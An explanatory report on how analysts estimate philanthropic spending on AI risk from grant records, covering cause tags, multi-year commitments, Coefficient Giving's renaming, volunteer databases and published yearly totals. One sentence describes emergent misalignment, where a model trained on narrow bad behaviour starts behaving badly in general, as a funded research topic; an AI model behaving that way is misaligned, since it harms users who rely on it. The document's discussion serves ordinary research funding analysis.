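# Estimating philanthropic spending on AI risk from grant databases and cause tags

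## What a grant record shows and what the estimates try to measure

Foundations and wealthy donors pay for research, policy work and training meant to reduce AI risk, which here means the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. There is no official figure for how much they spend on it each year. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships, events and other efforts to bring more people into the field), according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. This gives some idea of the scale, but it covers only one funder and the categories that funder chose.

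Official statistics exist for some other causes, even for the same donors. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from a foundation called Good Ventures, and the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put that foundation's giving to international development at $203.4 million in 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, breaks this total down by region, sector and type of recipient, including $155.5 million for health and population. No comparable body has defined a category for AI risk and collected figures for it. American private foundations must file a public tax return every year, but the form has no box for a cause. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists $377.4 million in charitable disbursements for the year to June 2024 as a single number. Anyone who wants a figure for AI risk has to compile it, usually from grant records, which are the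 entries in funders' published lists.

A few funders supply most of the relevant records. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised grant rounds since 2019, funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 mostly small grants, totalling just under $35 million, before its parent EA Funds announced in August 2026 that the fund would close and a successor would replace it. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs some funds of its own. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, profiles all of these and several newer funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest it keeps up to date.

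### The fields of a grant record

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* is a fairly typical record. The MATS program gives aspiring researchers talks, workshops and mentors in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability and governance.

| Field | Entry | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Open Philanthropy, which "recommended" the money | Who paid |
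| Recipient | AI Safety Support | How the money divides between this organisation and any partners in the program |
| Purpose | Support for the MATS program | The split between alignment, interpretability and governance |
| Amount | $2,381,609 | The size of each of the two grants behind this sum |
| Date | May 2024 | When the payments went out, and which months of work they cover |
| Tag | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Whether the work concerns AI, pandemics or some other threat |

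The last row matters most for an estimate because it shows the cause tag, the label that assigns a grant to a cause. This grant is clearly for AI safety, but it does not have Open Philanthropy's former "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" tag. Its tag is for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), meaning risks of severe harm on a worldwide scale, whatever their source. An analyst who adds up only the grants with the AI tag misses the whole $2.4 million. An analyst who also includes the GCR tag counts that money, but also counts a grant of about $35,000 to the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub for a biosecurity course and club events.

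Some other grants are hard to classify because their purpose lines are too short. Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023 (*Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*) lists four payments to the RAND Corporation totalling $26.7 million, each with the purpose "general support". RAND is a large policy research organisation that works on many subjects besides AI, so the analyst needs another source to find out what the money was for.

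Grant amounts can change after publication. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* lists four grants totaling about $4.02 million and includes a note that the funder updated the amount. What looks like an older copy of the same record lists three grants totaling about $3.29 million. Two people using the same method could get different totals if they downloaded the list at different times.

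Grant databases also have no standard set of fields. EA Funds' *Grants Database* can be filtered by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by cause, so the fund's name has to serve as a proxy. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the term of each grant, which helps with dates. It also shows that Packard put its 2025 grant for the International Dialogues on AI Safety under "Special Initiatives" but its 2026 grant for the same dialogues under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance".

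### Committed, paid, spent and directed money

The amount on a grant record is normally a commitment, money the funder has promised. The date is the date of the award, even if the payments run over several years. For example, Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* is a commitment of $38,920,000 over three years to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that works on security and new technology, particularly AI. The grant's row in the Good Ventures database has an award date but no term, so all $38.9 million counts in 2021 when the database is sorted by year, although the award averages about $13 million a year over its term.

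For this reason, commitments are uneven over time. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI safety portfolio in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Recipients could not have raised their spending that fast.

Payment dates can differ from award dates. Good Ventures' return for July 2022 to June 2023 shows $17.89 million paid to Georgetown for CSET, without identifying the award or awards behind it. Across the whole foundation, the return shows $369.4 million in grants recorded and $320.9 million paid in cash. Most of the difference is a $46.9 million increase in grants promised but not yet paid, which reached $188.2 million. The gap can be much wider at a new funder. Manifund cites a report from late September 2026 on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had reportedly approved more than $750 million in grant agreements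 across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million, and either figure could be defended as the amount it had given.

A third quantity, the recipient's spending, does not appear in the funder's records. A news report on CSET's website described a $42 million grant, apparently the August 2021 award, that would sustain the centre through 2025. Good Ventures' record gives an amount about $3 million lower and a three-year term, which would end more than a year earlier. A recipient can also save money, spend it late, or draw on several funders at once, so its yearly budget may not resemble any one funder's list of grants.

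Advisers also direct money they don't own. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, donors who work with Longview can pay into one of its funds or give directly to organisations it recommends. When they give directly, the money never passes through Longview, and a grant record exists only if the donor publishes one. Longview still reasonably counts the sum in its own total as money it moved. Manifund's figure for Longview's AI work in 2025, $60 million, is for money directed rather than owned. So is much of what Coefficient Giving reports, since it recommends grants for others to pay. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million that year, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, and none of that money appears on Good Ventures' tax return.

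Recipients' spending is the closest measure of how much philanthropy spends in a year, followed by payments. Most published estimates use commitments instead, because that is what the databases record.

### Which work counts

The other decision is scope, meaning which grants to count, and some are easy to classify. Under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a June 2025 grant of $396,000 to Meridian for research on emergent misalignment. This happens when a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. The grant is for technical safety research, which any estimate of AI risk spending would include. Grants for AI policy are nearly as clear a case, such as the $8.3 million awarded in the same month to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for its AI Security and Stability Program.

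Field-building is harder to count because the people it brings in can move between causes. ML4Good received $954,911 that month for AI safety bootcamps, under the GCR tag. Leaving out such grants gives a fair picture of current research and policy work, but it understates what donors spend to reduce the risk. Recipients also don't always separate research from field-building. The announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments made during 2025 to expand both a safety lab's research and its field-building, and an outsider has no obvious way to divide the sum.

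The scopes of the estimates diverge sharply on AI ethics and fairness. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat it as a separate movement, concerned mainly with bias, discrimination, transparency and power, while the extreme-risk movement concentrates on severe to catastrophic harm. They concede that the line is blurred, because people in both movements are concerned with manipulation, misinformation and independent auditing. Good Ventures' return for 2022–23, for example, lists $23,245 to the University of Pavia for a course titled "Ethics, Law and AI". The title suggests ethics in the broad sense, but the funder cares about catastrophe, and the return gives no other information for classifying the grant.

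Grants for AI for social good fund AI as a tool for some other end, such as tracking wildlife or reading medical scans. They don't belong in a total for AI risk, but a keyword search for "artificial intelligence" will include them. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to faculty about a call for proposals on global health and wellbeing, warns applicants to distinguish AI-enabled interventions from projects that study, govern or prepare for AI's effects on society. The second group is still broader than work on catastrophic risk.

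Many grants fall between these types. The same Good Ventures return lists $6.0 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on "AI and computing trends and impacts", which could be groundwork for AI policy or ordinary economics of technology. It also lists a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists covering both AI and biosecurity, and the analyst has to decide whether to count all of it, half of it, or none.

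The right scope depends on what the total is for, and no database can determine it, because tags reflect how a funder arranges its own work. Donors who want to know whether a cause is neglected need a narrow figure for the work they might support, preferably in yearly spending. Grant applicants care more about new commitments and which funders take applications. Manifund compiles its bulletin for applicants, donors and would-be grantmakers. Historians can use a broad scope and a long period. Campos and Schiff, for instance, cite $330 million in Open Philanthropy grants by 2023 when they explain how the field grew.

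Critics use the totals too, and some would dispute what belongs in them. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving became a target because its founders and staff were early sympathisers with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument about Coefficient Giving's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people in the field hold that the grant sped up AI development and so added to the risk. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Coefficient Giving some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. A spending total has to classify grants by purpose, since nobody can yet measure their effect, so the $30 million counts. Readers who think the grant did harm will still find it odd to list it as money spent on reducing AI risk.

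### From records to a total

Estimates built from grant records follow roughly the same recipe, and Manifund's bulletin can serve to illustrate it.

1. **Choose the funders.** Manifund's summary table has 13. It leaves out, among others, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose grants page for 2025 lists $7.08 million.
2. **Choose the tags.** For Coefficient Giving in 2025, Manifund adds two funds, Navigating Transformative AI ($324.3 million) and GCR Opportunities ($85.0 million). Dropping the second would cut the figure by a fifth. Where a funder has no usable tags the analyst must make some: the author of *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* looked through the websites of 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended for funding, and assigned each to one or two causes.
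3. **Add the amounts.** This means picking a rule for dates. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is $68 million in the year of the award, or about $23 million in each of three years.
4. **Remove repeats.** Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million in 2025 to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own, so the same dollar can turn up in both lists.
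5. **Allow for what is missing.** The successor to the Long-Term Future Fund plans to keep some grants out of its public database when publicity could harm the work. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, publishes no yearly figures at all; Manifund puts it down for about $15 million in 2025 and marks the number as an estimate.

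## How funders and databases label grants

Some cause tags describe the work a grant pays for. Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations, assigns subject codes this way. Most of the tags that analysts rely on for AI risk are program tags, which record which of the funder's teams or funds made the grant. A team's name usually indicates the kind of work it funds, since a team for AI risk mostly funds work on AI risk. But two teams at one funder can pay for the same project, and a funder can rename a team or change its remit while the grantees' work stays the same.

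### Open Philanthropy's tags

Each record in Open Philanthropy's database had a field called "Focus Area". Open Philanthropy grouped these areas under broad headings, and "Global Catastrophic Risks" covered four: Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness, Forecasting, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and Potential Risks from Advanced AI. Roughly speaking, the AI program funded research and policy work, and the capacity-building program funded courses, fellowships and events.

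The division was loose, though. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $441,613 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, for "AI Governance Field-building". Two months later, a $6.65 million grant to FAR.AI for "AI Field Building" got the GCR tag. A cybersecurity bootcamp at the company Conjecture got the AI tag, while ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps got the GCR tag in the same month. The AI tag also covers some work that isn't specific to AI, such as a $2.32 million grant to Global Shield for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy".

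The MATS training program shows how widely tags can scatter a single project's grants. The $2,381,609 grant of May 2024, tagged GCR, was only part of the funding for the program's sixth and seventh cohorts. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists another $3,382,029 from June 2024, with the same tag but a different recipient. The titles of the two records differ only in the recipient's name, so an analyst could easily delete one as a duplicate. But the amounts differ, and the June record looks like additional money. The two grants total about $5.76 million, none of which appears in a search for the AI tag.

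The same search does find other MATS grants. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* has the AI tag. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* and *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* are also in the AI focus area, according to their descriptions. The table lists these grants with four other records for the program.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Focus area |
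|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | AI |
| June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | GCR community |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | AI in the description, GCR in a list of related grants |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | GCR capacity building |
| June 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | GCR capacity building |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | AI |
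| December 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | AI |

These seven records total about $9.35 million. According to their descriptions, $2.35 million, or a quarter, belongs to the AI focus area. Open Philanthropy placed the November 2023 grant in the AI focus area in its description but labelled it GCR capacity building elsewhere on the site. Counting that grant by its label lowers the AI share to 17%. The June 2023 description names the focus area as "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", apparently an earlier name for the capacity-building program. An exact search for the later name would miss this description.

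Two teams were probably funding MATS. The October and December 2024 grants were for scholars' and mentors' research, while the larger GCR grants supported the program as a whole, but the April 2023 grant doesn't fit that pattern. The December grant's tag may also have changed since then. Open Philanthropy's site lists two grants for the same cohort's research, totalling $2,321,550, as GCR capacity building. If the $660,000 grant is one of them, merging the two records moved it out of the AI total.

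Good Ventures lists its June 2025 grant to BlueDot Impact in a single record, as $25,649,888 over three years for general support. It describes BlueDot's mission as building the workforce needed to "safely navigate transformative AI", so the money is almost certainly for AI risk if field-building counts. Good Ventures places the grant under GCR capacity building in the description and labels it only "Global Catastrophic Risks" in its database. A search for the AI tag misses the grant under either name.

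The label "Global Catastrophic Risks" is also ambiguous. On Open Philanthropy's site, it was the heading for all four focus areas, including AI. In Good Ventures' database, it marks grants from the capacity-building program, and AI has a separate tag. Someone who combines the two lists without noticing this could mistake the capacity-building grants for all the grants in the four focus areas.

In one copy of the Good Ventures database, the 20 grants on the opening page all date from June 2025. Thirteen have the AI tag and total $29.2 million. Three others have the GCR tag and total $26.8 million. These went to BlueDot, ML4Good and Successif, which offers consulting on AI safety management. All three are for AI safety, so the AI tag covers only 52% of the AI money on that page. One month with one very large grant can't establish a general rate, but an analyst compiling a total for 2025 would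 still have to account for that grant.

Counting every grant with the GCR tag as AI risk spending would have worked fairly well in that period. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists ten grants from March to June 2025, totalling $37.1 million. Judging by their titles or, in BlueDot's case, its mission, seven of them are for AI safety or alignment, and these account for 97% of the money. Without BlueDot's grant, the share is 89%. The other three are a research exploration at Atlas Computing, a fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and an exit grant to Non-Trivial. Some of that money may also have gone to AI work, but this isn't clear from the titles.

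### What the renaming does to a time series

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, its programs became funds that other donors can join. The AI fund is called Navigating Transformative AI. Most of the capacity-building program's remaining work went to the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund. According to a staff post, *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the two funds now split the program's work, but the team has the same members and structure as before. The post adds that the program "always had a mix" of AI work and work that cut across several risks.

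The new AI label is therefore broader than the old one. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building among the work the fund supports. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* is for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, including academic research, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. But the page lists AI and bioengineering as its main concerns, so this label still covers some AI work.

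Relabeling grants can make a yearly series show growth when giving hasn't changed. Suppose a funder gives $100 million a year through its AI program and $60 million through a capacity-building program, with $40 million of the latter going to AI. The funder then moves that $40 million into a new AI fund. The amount labeled AI rises from $100 million to $140 million, and the amount labeled capacity-building falls from $60 million to $20 million, but the funder still gives the same amounts to the same recipients. An analyst who joined the old AI tag to the new AI fund would report 40% growth.

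The break appears when an analyst combines a file downloaded before November 2025 with a newer list. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund's database contains most of the grants that the fund has made "throughout its history". The GCR Opportunities page shows more than $400 million in grants, against the $85.0 million that Manifund found for that fund in 2025, so Coefficient Giving must have sorted at least some older grants into the new funds. A series taken entirely from the new lists may therefore be reasonably consistent. Adding the two labels together in every year, as Manifund did for 2025, avoids most of the problem but includes some work on pandemics and other risks.

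The new arrangement also makes it harder to separate research and policy from field-building. Under the old tags, an analyst could get a rough figure for research and policy by leaving out the capacity-building program. The new AI fund puts both under one name. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, a call for applications, says that many grants will have "both direct and capacity-building components", so reading the grant descriptions would only partly separate them.

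*The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that each fund now has its own set of featured grants instead of one central database, so there are also more lists to collect. Some entries group several similar grants, as the MATS entries did, so the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of grants.

A fund's label also no longer identifies one main donor. Coefficient Giving (2025) described the funds as pools for money from several donors when it announced the change. In the staff post, it accepted that donors' preferences may make the division of spending across the funds differ from what its own staff would consider ideal. The AI fund's total could rise because a new donor contributes, Good Ventures gives more, or Coefficient Giving moves work between funds. The label doesn't show which of these happened, and the fund pages name only contributors who agree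 to be named.

### Fund names and missing tags

EA Funds publishes a database of 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025, which uses the fund's name in place of a cause tag. There are four funds: Animal Welfare, EA Infrastructure, Global Health & Development, and Long-Term Future. AI grants are most likely to be in the Long-Term Future Fund, but its name refers to a time horizon, and the fund's scope was never limited to AI. The grant descriptions are also short. EA Funds used to publish payout reports in which fund managers explained their reasoning, but replaced them with a database of project summaries because the reports took too much time.

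This label is no longer reliable either, because the Transformative AI Fund has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, and EA Funds describes the overlap between their scopes as substantial but not exact. The new fund won't support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons unless it also concerns AI. It does accept projects on what EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* calls "flourishing futures and digital sentience", meaning how good the long-run future could be and whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. EA Funds expects these to be a minority of grants, but they fall outside AI risk as most estimates define it. Counting the whole fund as AI risk will therefore include some work on digital sentience, just as counting the whole of the old fund would have included some biosecurity. EA Funds plans quarterly reports with totals by cause area, which should be more useful than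 the fund's name because they would describe the work itself.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, publishes a list of grants with columns for the date, recipient, purpose and amount, but not the cause. In October 2026, the list included $100,000 for dialogues on how AI affects nuclear risk and $80,000 for work on how a conflict in space could turn nuclear. A reader can separate the two using their descriptions, but might still be unsure whether to count the dialogues as AI risk, nuclear risk or half of each.

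The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations without cause tags. Manifund reports that most of the fund's grants go to reducing existential risk from AI, and lists $35 million and 89 grants for it in 2025. The hand-made classification of the fund's 2025 round also has 89 organisations, so Manifund seems to have counted the whole round as AI safety. This shortcut is defensible for a funder with such a strong focus, but the fund's stated aim, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, is wider. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the fund include liability laws, off-switches, AI assistance for human intelligence, and healthcare technology that uses AI. Most definitions of risk reduction would exclude the healthcare tools.

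### Databases built by outsiders

Several volunteers have tried to combine the funders' lists in databases. These are often the only convenient way to search across funders, but they keep the funders' labels and introduce some new errors.

The oldest of these databases is the Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik created and maintains with contributions from Issa Rice. Development began in January 2017. In a post written shortly before the planned launch at the end of 2019, Rice says the site covers individual donors, mostly from effective altruism and the related rationality community, as well as foundations such as Gates, Ford, Hewlett and Good Ventures. It has separate pages for donors, for recipients, and for each pair of donor and recipient. Most donations have a cause area, and users can filter by it on most pages.

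The filter's accuracy depends on how consistently the tags are worded. Rice concedes that he and Naik had assigned cause areas in "a somewhat ad hoc manner", with the same cause phrased in different ways and a messy hierarchy of broader and narrower causes. If one donation is tagged "AI safety" and another "AI risk", a filter for either phrase may miss the other. Recipient pages have no filter, on the grounds that most recipients work within a single cause. That is reasonable for a small charity devoted to AI alignment, but not for RAND or a university. The site also had no regular update schedule, so the most recent year could be complete for one donor and nearly empty for another.

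OpenBook followed in early 2023, with about 4,000 grants and a simpler interface. The announcement, *OpenBook*, and the developer's replies to comments describe how the data came together:

1. The developer imported the Donations List Website's data, which Naik and Rice had made freely available.
2. Because some of it was out of date, the developer added the previous year's grants from EA Funds, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
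3. The developer removed some donations by the Gates Foundation and by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because they dominated the data and "weren't very EA".

Removing a few giant donations makes sense on a site for browsing effective altruist grants, but it can distort totals computed from the downloaded data. The list doesn't show that any donations are missing. Anyone estimating all philanthropic spending on AI risk would need to check whether any of the removed donations should be included.

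Soon after the launch, a user also noticed separate entries for the "Centre for Effective Altruism" and the "Center for Effective Altruism", and for the "Against Malaria Foundation" with and without its initials. Duplicate names split a recipient's funding in two and make repeated grants harder to spot, though they don't change a cause total by themselves. Another user reported that many of the cause tags were wrong. The developer thought the stored tags were correct but the site displayed them wrongly after a search, and later reported a fix.

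A third commenter pointed out that each source had its own naming convention and that some left the cause blank. The commenter suggested keeping the original tags in a column called "labels" and mapping each one to a few broad categories that add up to 100%. This would group different names for the same cause and count each dollar once. Otherwise, a $1 million grant tagged both "AI" and "biosecurity" adds $1 million to each cause, and the total across causes exceeds what the funders gave.

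The proposal works well when different labels mean the same cause, but not when one program tag covers several causes. Mapping "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" to AI counts some biosecurity grants as AI spending, while giving it its own category leaves BlueDot's $25.6 million out of the AI total. An analyst could divide the tag by a fixed percentage, but the right percentage will vary from year to year, and finding it means reading the grants. Grants with blank tags must either go into an "unknown" category, which keeps the sum at 100% but understates every named cause, or be assigned by guesswork.

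Maintenance is a further weakness. OpenBook's developer planned to spend no more than about three hours a month on updates. Scripts could read the files that Open Philanthropy and EA Funds published, but someone had to copy grants from some smaller programs by hand. Foerster (2026), in *EA Grants Database*, introduced a newer site designed to need little upkeep. It uses only data that funders already publish and are likely to maintain, and Foerster can update it by running a script that takes seconds.

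A script can also fail without anyone noticing. On the day of the announcement in February 2026, a user filtered the site for Coefficient Giving and found no grants since September, although the funder's own page for farm animal welfare showed newer ones. One possible cause is Coefficient Giving's switch from a central database to separate fund lists in November 2025, since a script still reading the old database would have found no new grants. Three days later another user noticed that the smallest grants all looked like parsing errors, which are false entries created when a script misreads its source. Foerster reported fixing each problem within three hours. The false entries were small, so they would have affected a count of grants more than a dollar total, but four or five missing months from the largest funder would have distorted any yearly figure.

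Copies of a grant record can also have different tags. Open Philanthropy's old list put a 2025 grant of $4.1 million to Epoch AI under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Longterm Wiki, a reference site that copies grant records, labels the same grant "Global Catastrophic Risks" on its page *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, though the description below the label still places it in the AI focus area. Amounts can differ too. Good Ventures lists $326,630 to Epistea for an AI safety conference, while a summary on Open Philanthropy's site gives $200,000 under the same title. A script that identifies duplicates by recipient and amount would keep both records.

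## Totals made by adding up tagged grants

Most published estimates of philanthropic spending on AI risk are yearly sums of the grants whose tag or fund name seems to fit. The totals run from about $40 million for 2019 to more than $560 million for 2025. Giving has certainly grown, but the estimates also differ in which funders they include, how they date awards and what guesses were used to fill gaps, so the difference between two of them is a poor measure of growth.

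### Early figures for 2019 and 2020

*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that about $40 million was spent on AI risk in 2019, a tenth of the $416 million it estimates effective altruists spent on all causes. It averages Open Philanthropy's grants to each cause over 2017 to 2019, because the grants were uneven and often lasted three years or more. For other donors to long-run causes and movement-building, it adds up the medium-sized donors the author knew of, rounds the total up to $30 million a year, and divides this among the causes based on the author's impression.

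Because of the averaging, the $40 million describes a typical year between 2017 and 2019, so it is too low for 2019 if giving rose over that period. The author considered the guess about other donors small compared with Open Philanthropy's total of about $260 million, but much of that total went to unrelated causes. The guess makes up about a quarter of the roughly $120 million in the rows for long-run causes and movement-building.

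In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk between $10 million and $50 million, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023). Both ends of that range appear in Hilton's summary of 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of the problem. The summary gives around $50 million for 2020, but a footnote says that even $1 billion spent on advancing AI would be around 100 times the spending on reducing its risks, which implies only about $10 million.

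### McAleese's overview

To help people find funding for AI safety work, McAleese first estimated how much there was. He defined AI safety narrowly, as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and excluded fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. In practice, the grants he took from the databases also funded some training. One of his examples of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants is the $245,000 for MATS that went to Conjecture in 2023.

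He analysed the grants of Open Philanthropy and other funders with a short program and charted the totals by year. The main results were these:

- **Open Philanthropy** had spent about $336 million on AI safety since its start, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given to all causes. It spent about $46 million in 2023.
- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund** had given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019, including about $30 million in 2023.
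- **The Long-Term Future Fund** had given about $10 million to AI safety since 2017, including $4.3 million in 2023.

The chart also includes the FTX Future Fund, which operated for a few months in 2022.

The Long-Term Future Fund's database has no cause tags, so McAleese assumed that two thirds of its grants in 2023 were for AI safety. The fund granted $6.67 million that year, and two thirds of this is $4.4 million, close to his figure. But he estimated that AI safety received only half of the $20 million the fund had spent since 2017, so applying the two-thirds rule to the whole period would give over $13 million, a third too much. This error would have little effect on the overall total, because the fund is much smaller than Open Philanthropy.

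Open Philanthropy's figure depends heavily on a few large grants. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but the average was $1.67 million. A $6.9 million grant to Epoch AI in April 2023 accounts for 15% of that year's total, so a single wrong tag or date can noticeably change an annual figure.

In a category called "Other", McAleese's chart includes one-off cryptocurrency gifts of $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute. The chart excludes a $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. That gift was about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in its history, and the institute could not have spent it in a year. Leaving it out seems right for an estimate of spending, but an estimate of money promised to the cause would be far too low without it.

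He considered the chart conservative because it leaves out smaller funds, most individual donors, academic grants, and companies' own safety teams. He estimated the last two by other methods. He also subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice.

### Awards that cover several years

According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much because it often makes large grants that last several years. He cites a 2021 award of $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246, after an update in April 2024. The award renewed one that Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists as $5,555,550 over five years from August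 2016.

The table shows the two CHAI awards counted in full at the date of award and then spread evenly over their five-year terms, assuming that each term began in the month of the award.

| Year | Counted at award ($ millions) | Spread evenly ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.56 | 0.46 |
| 2017 to 2020, each year | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 11.96 | 3.04 |
| 2022 to 2025, each year | 0 | 2.39 |
| Total | 17.51 | 17.51 |

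If each grant is counted in the year it was awarded, CHAI's funding drops to zero after 2016, jumps to $12 million in 2021 and drops to zero again. If each grant is spread evenly over its term, funding roughly doubles between 2020 and 2022, with a small peak in 2021 because the two grants' terms overlap by seven months. The second version is probably much closer to what the centre had available to spend.

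Averaging over several years, as 80,000 Hours did, only partly solves this problem. Its average for 2017 to 2019 includes neither CHAI award, although the 2016 award was worth about $1.1 million a year at the time. An average for 2016 to 2018 would have included the whole 2016 award, adding $1.9 million a year. Such errors would mostly cancel out across hundreds of awards of similar size, but not when a few awards make up much of the total.

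Spreading a grant over several years can misstate when the money is spent, since a new centre may spend very little in its first year while it hires staff. A spread series is also slow to show changes in a funder's decisions. If Open Philanthropy had stopped making awards at the end of 2021, the CHAI money would still have appeared as $2.4 million of giving in 2025.

### Two totals for 2024

The comments on McAleese's overview contain two very different totals for 2024. A commenter compiled a total of $189 million, partly from the overview. McAleese later analysed the year's grant data, arrived at $111.2 million, and updated his chart to match in January 2025.

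| Source of money | Commenter's table ($ millions) | McAleese's table ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, or Jaan Tallinn | 20 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| US National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 |
| AI companies' own safety work | 30 | – |
| UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce | 20 | – |
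| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | – | 9.9 |
| Other | 2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 189 | 111.2 |

Much of the $78 million gap comes from the $50 million the commenter included for AI companies and the British taskforce, which McAleese left out of his table. None of that money is philanthropic. The $20 million for the taskforce was also a guess, because the government had announced £100 million and the commenter didn't know how many years it would cover.

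Most of the remaining difference comes from forecasts that turned out too high. The commenter projected Open Philanthropy's $80 million from past giving, whereas McAleese took $63.6 million from the grant data. For the Future of Life Institute, the commenter assumed that it might sell its cryptocurrency for $300 million and give the money away over ten years. That comes to $30 million a year, but the commenter expected the true figure to be far lower. McAleese's $5 million was also an estimate, based on grant programs the institute had announced, but it looks more plausible given the $7.08 million on the institute's grants page for 2025.

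Removing all government and company money, including a small industry fund in the "Other" row, leaves about $134 million in the commenter's table and $88 million in McAleese's. More than half of the remaining difference comes from the Future of Life Institute. For the three main grantmakers alone, the totals are $102 million and $80.8 million.

McAleese's lower figures may be too low, because he made them within weeks of the end of the year, when funders may not yet have published all their awards. His figure of $13.2 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund looks especially doubtful. He started from a total of $19.86 million for all the fund's grants and counted almost exactly two thirds of it, the same share he had used for the Long-Term Future Fund. But according to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's homepage now lists a 2024 total of $41 million. That total may include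 grants made outside the main round, but McAleese's figure would then still be incomplete.

### Spreadsheets that follow giving over time

Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022) combined public records from several funders into a yearly series that begins in 2012 and covers $2.6 billion in grants. The sources included Open Philanthropy's database, the FTX Future Fund's grants, EA Funds, and reports by GiveWell, which recommends charities mostly in global health. Maule used his own judgement to sort Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into a few broad causes. He left about 20% of Open Philanthropy's money out of the summary because it went to areas such as criminal justice reform.

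The summary has no separate category for AI, which it includes under longtermism (concern for the long-run future) and catastrophic risk. One reader tried to separate out the AI grants for 2022 and found $20 million from the FTX Future Fund but only $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy, all of it in one grant for a fellowship. The reader concluded that FTX had given over ten times as much.

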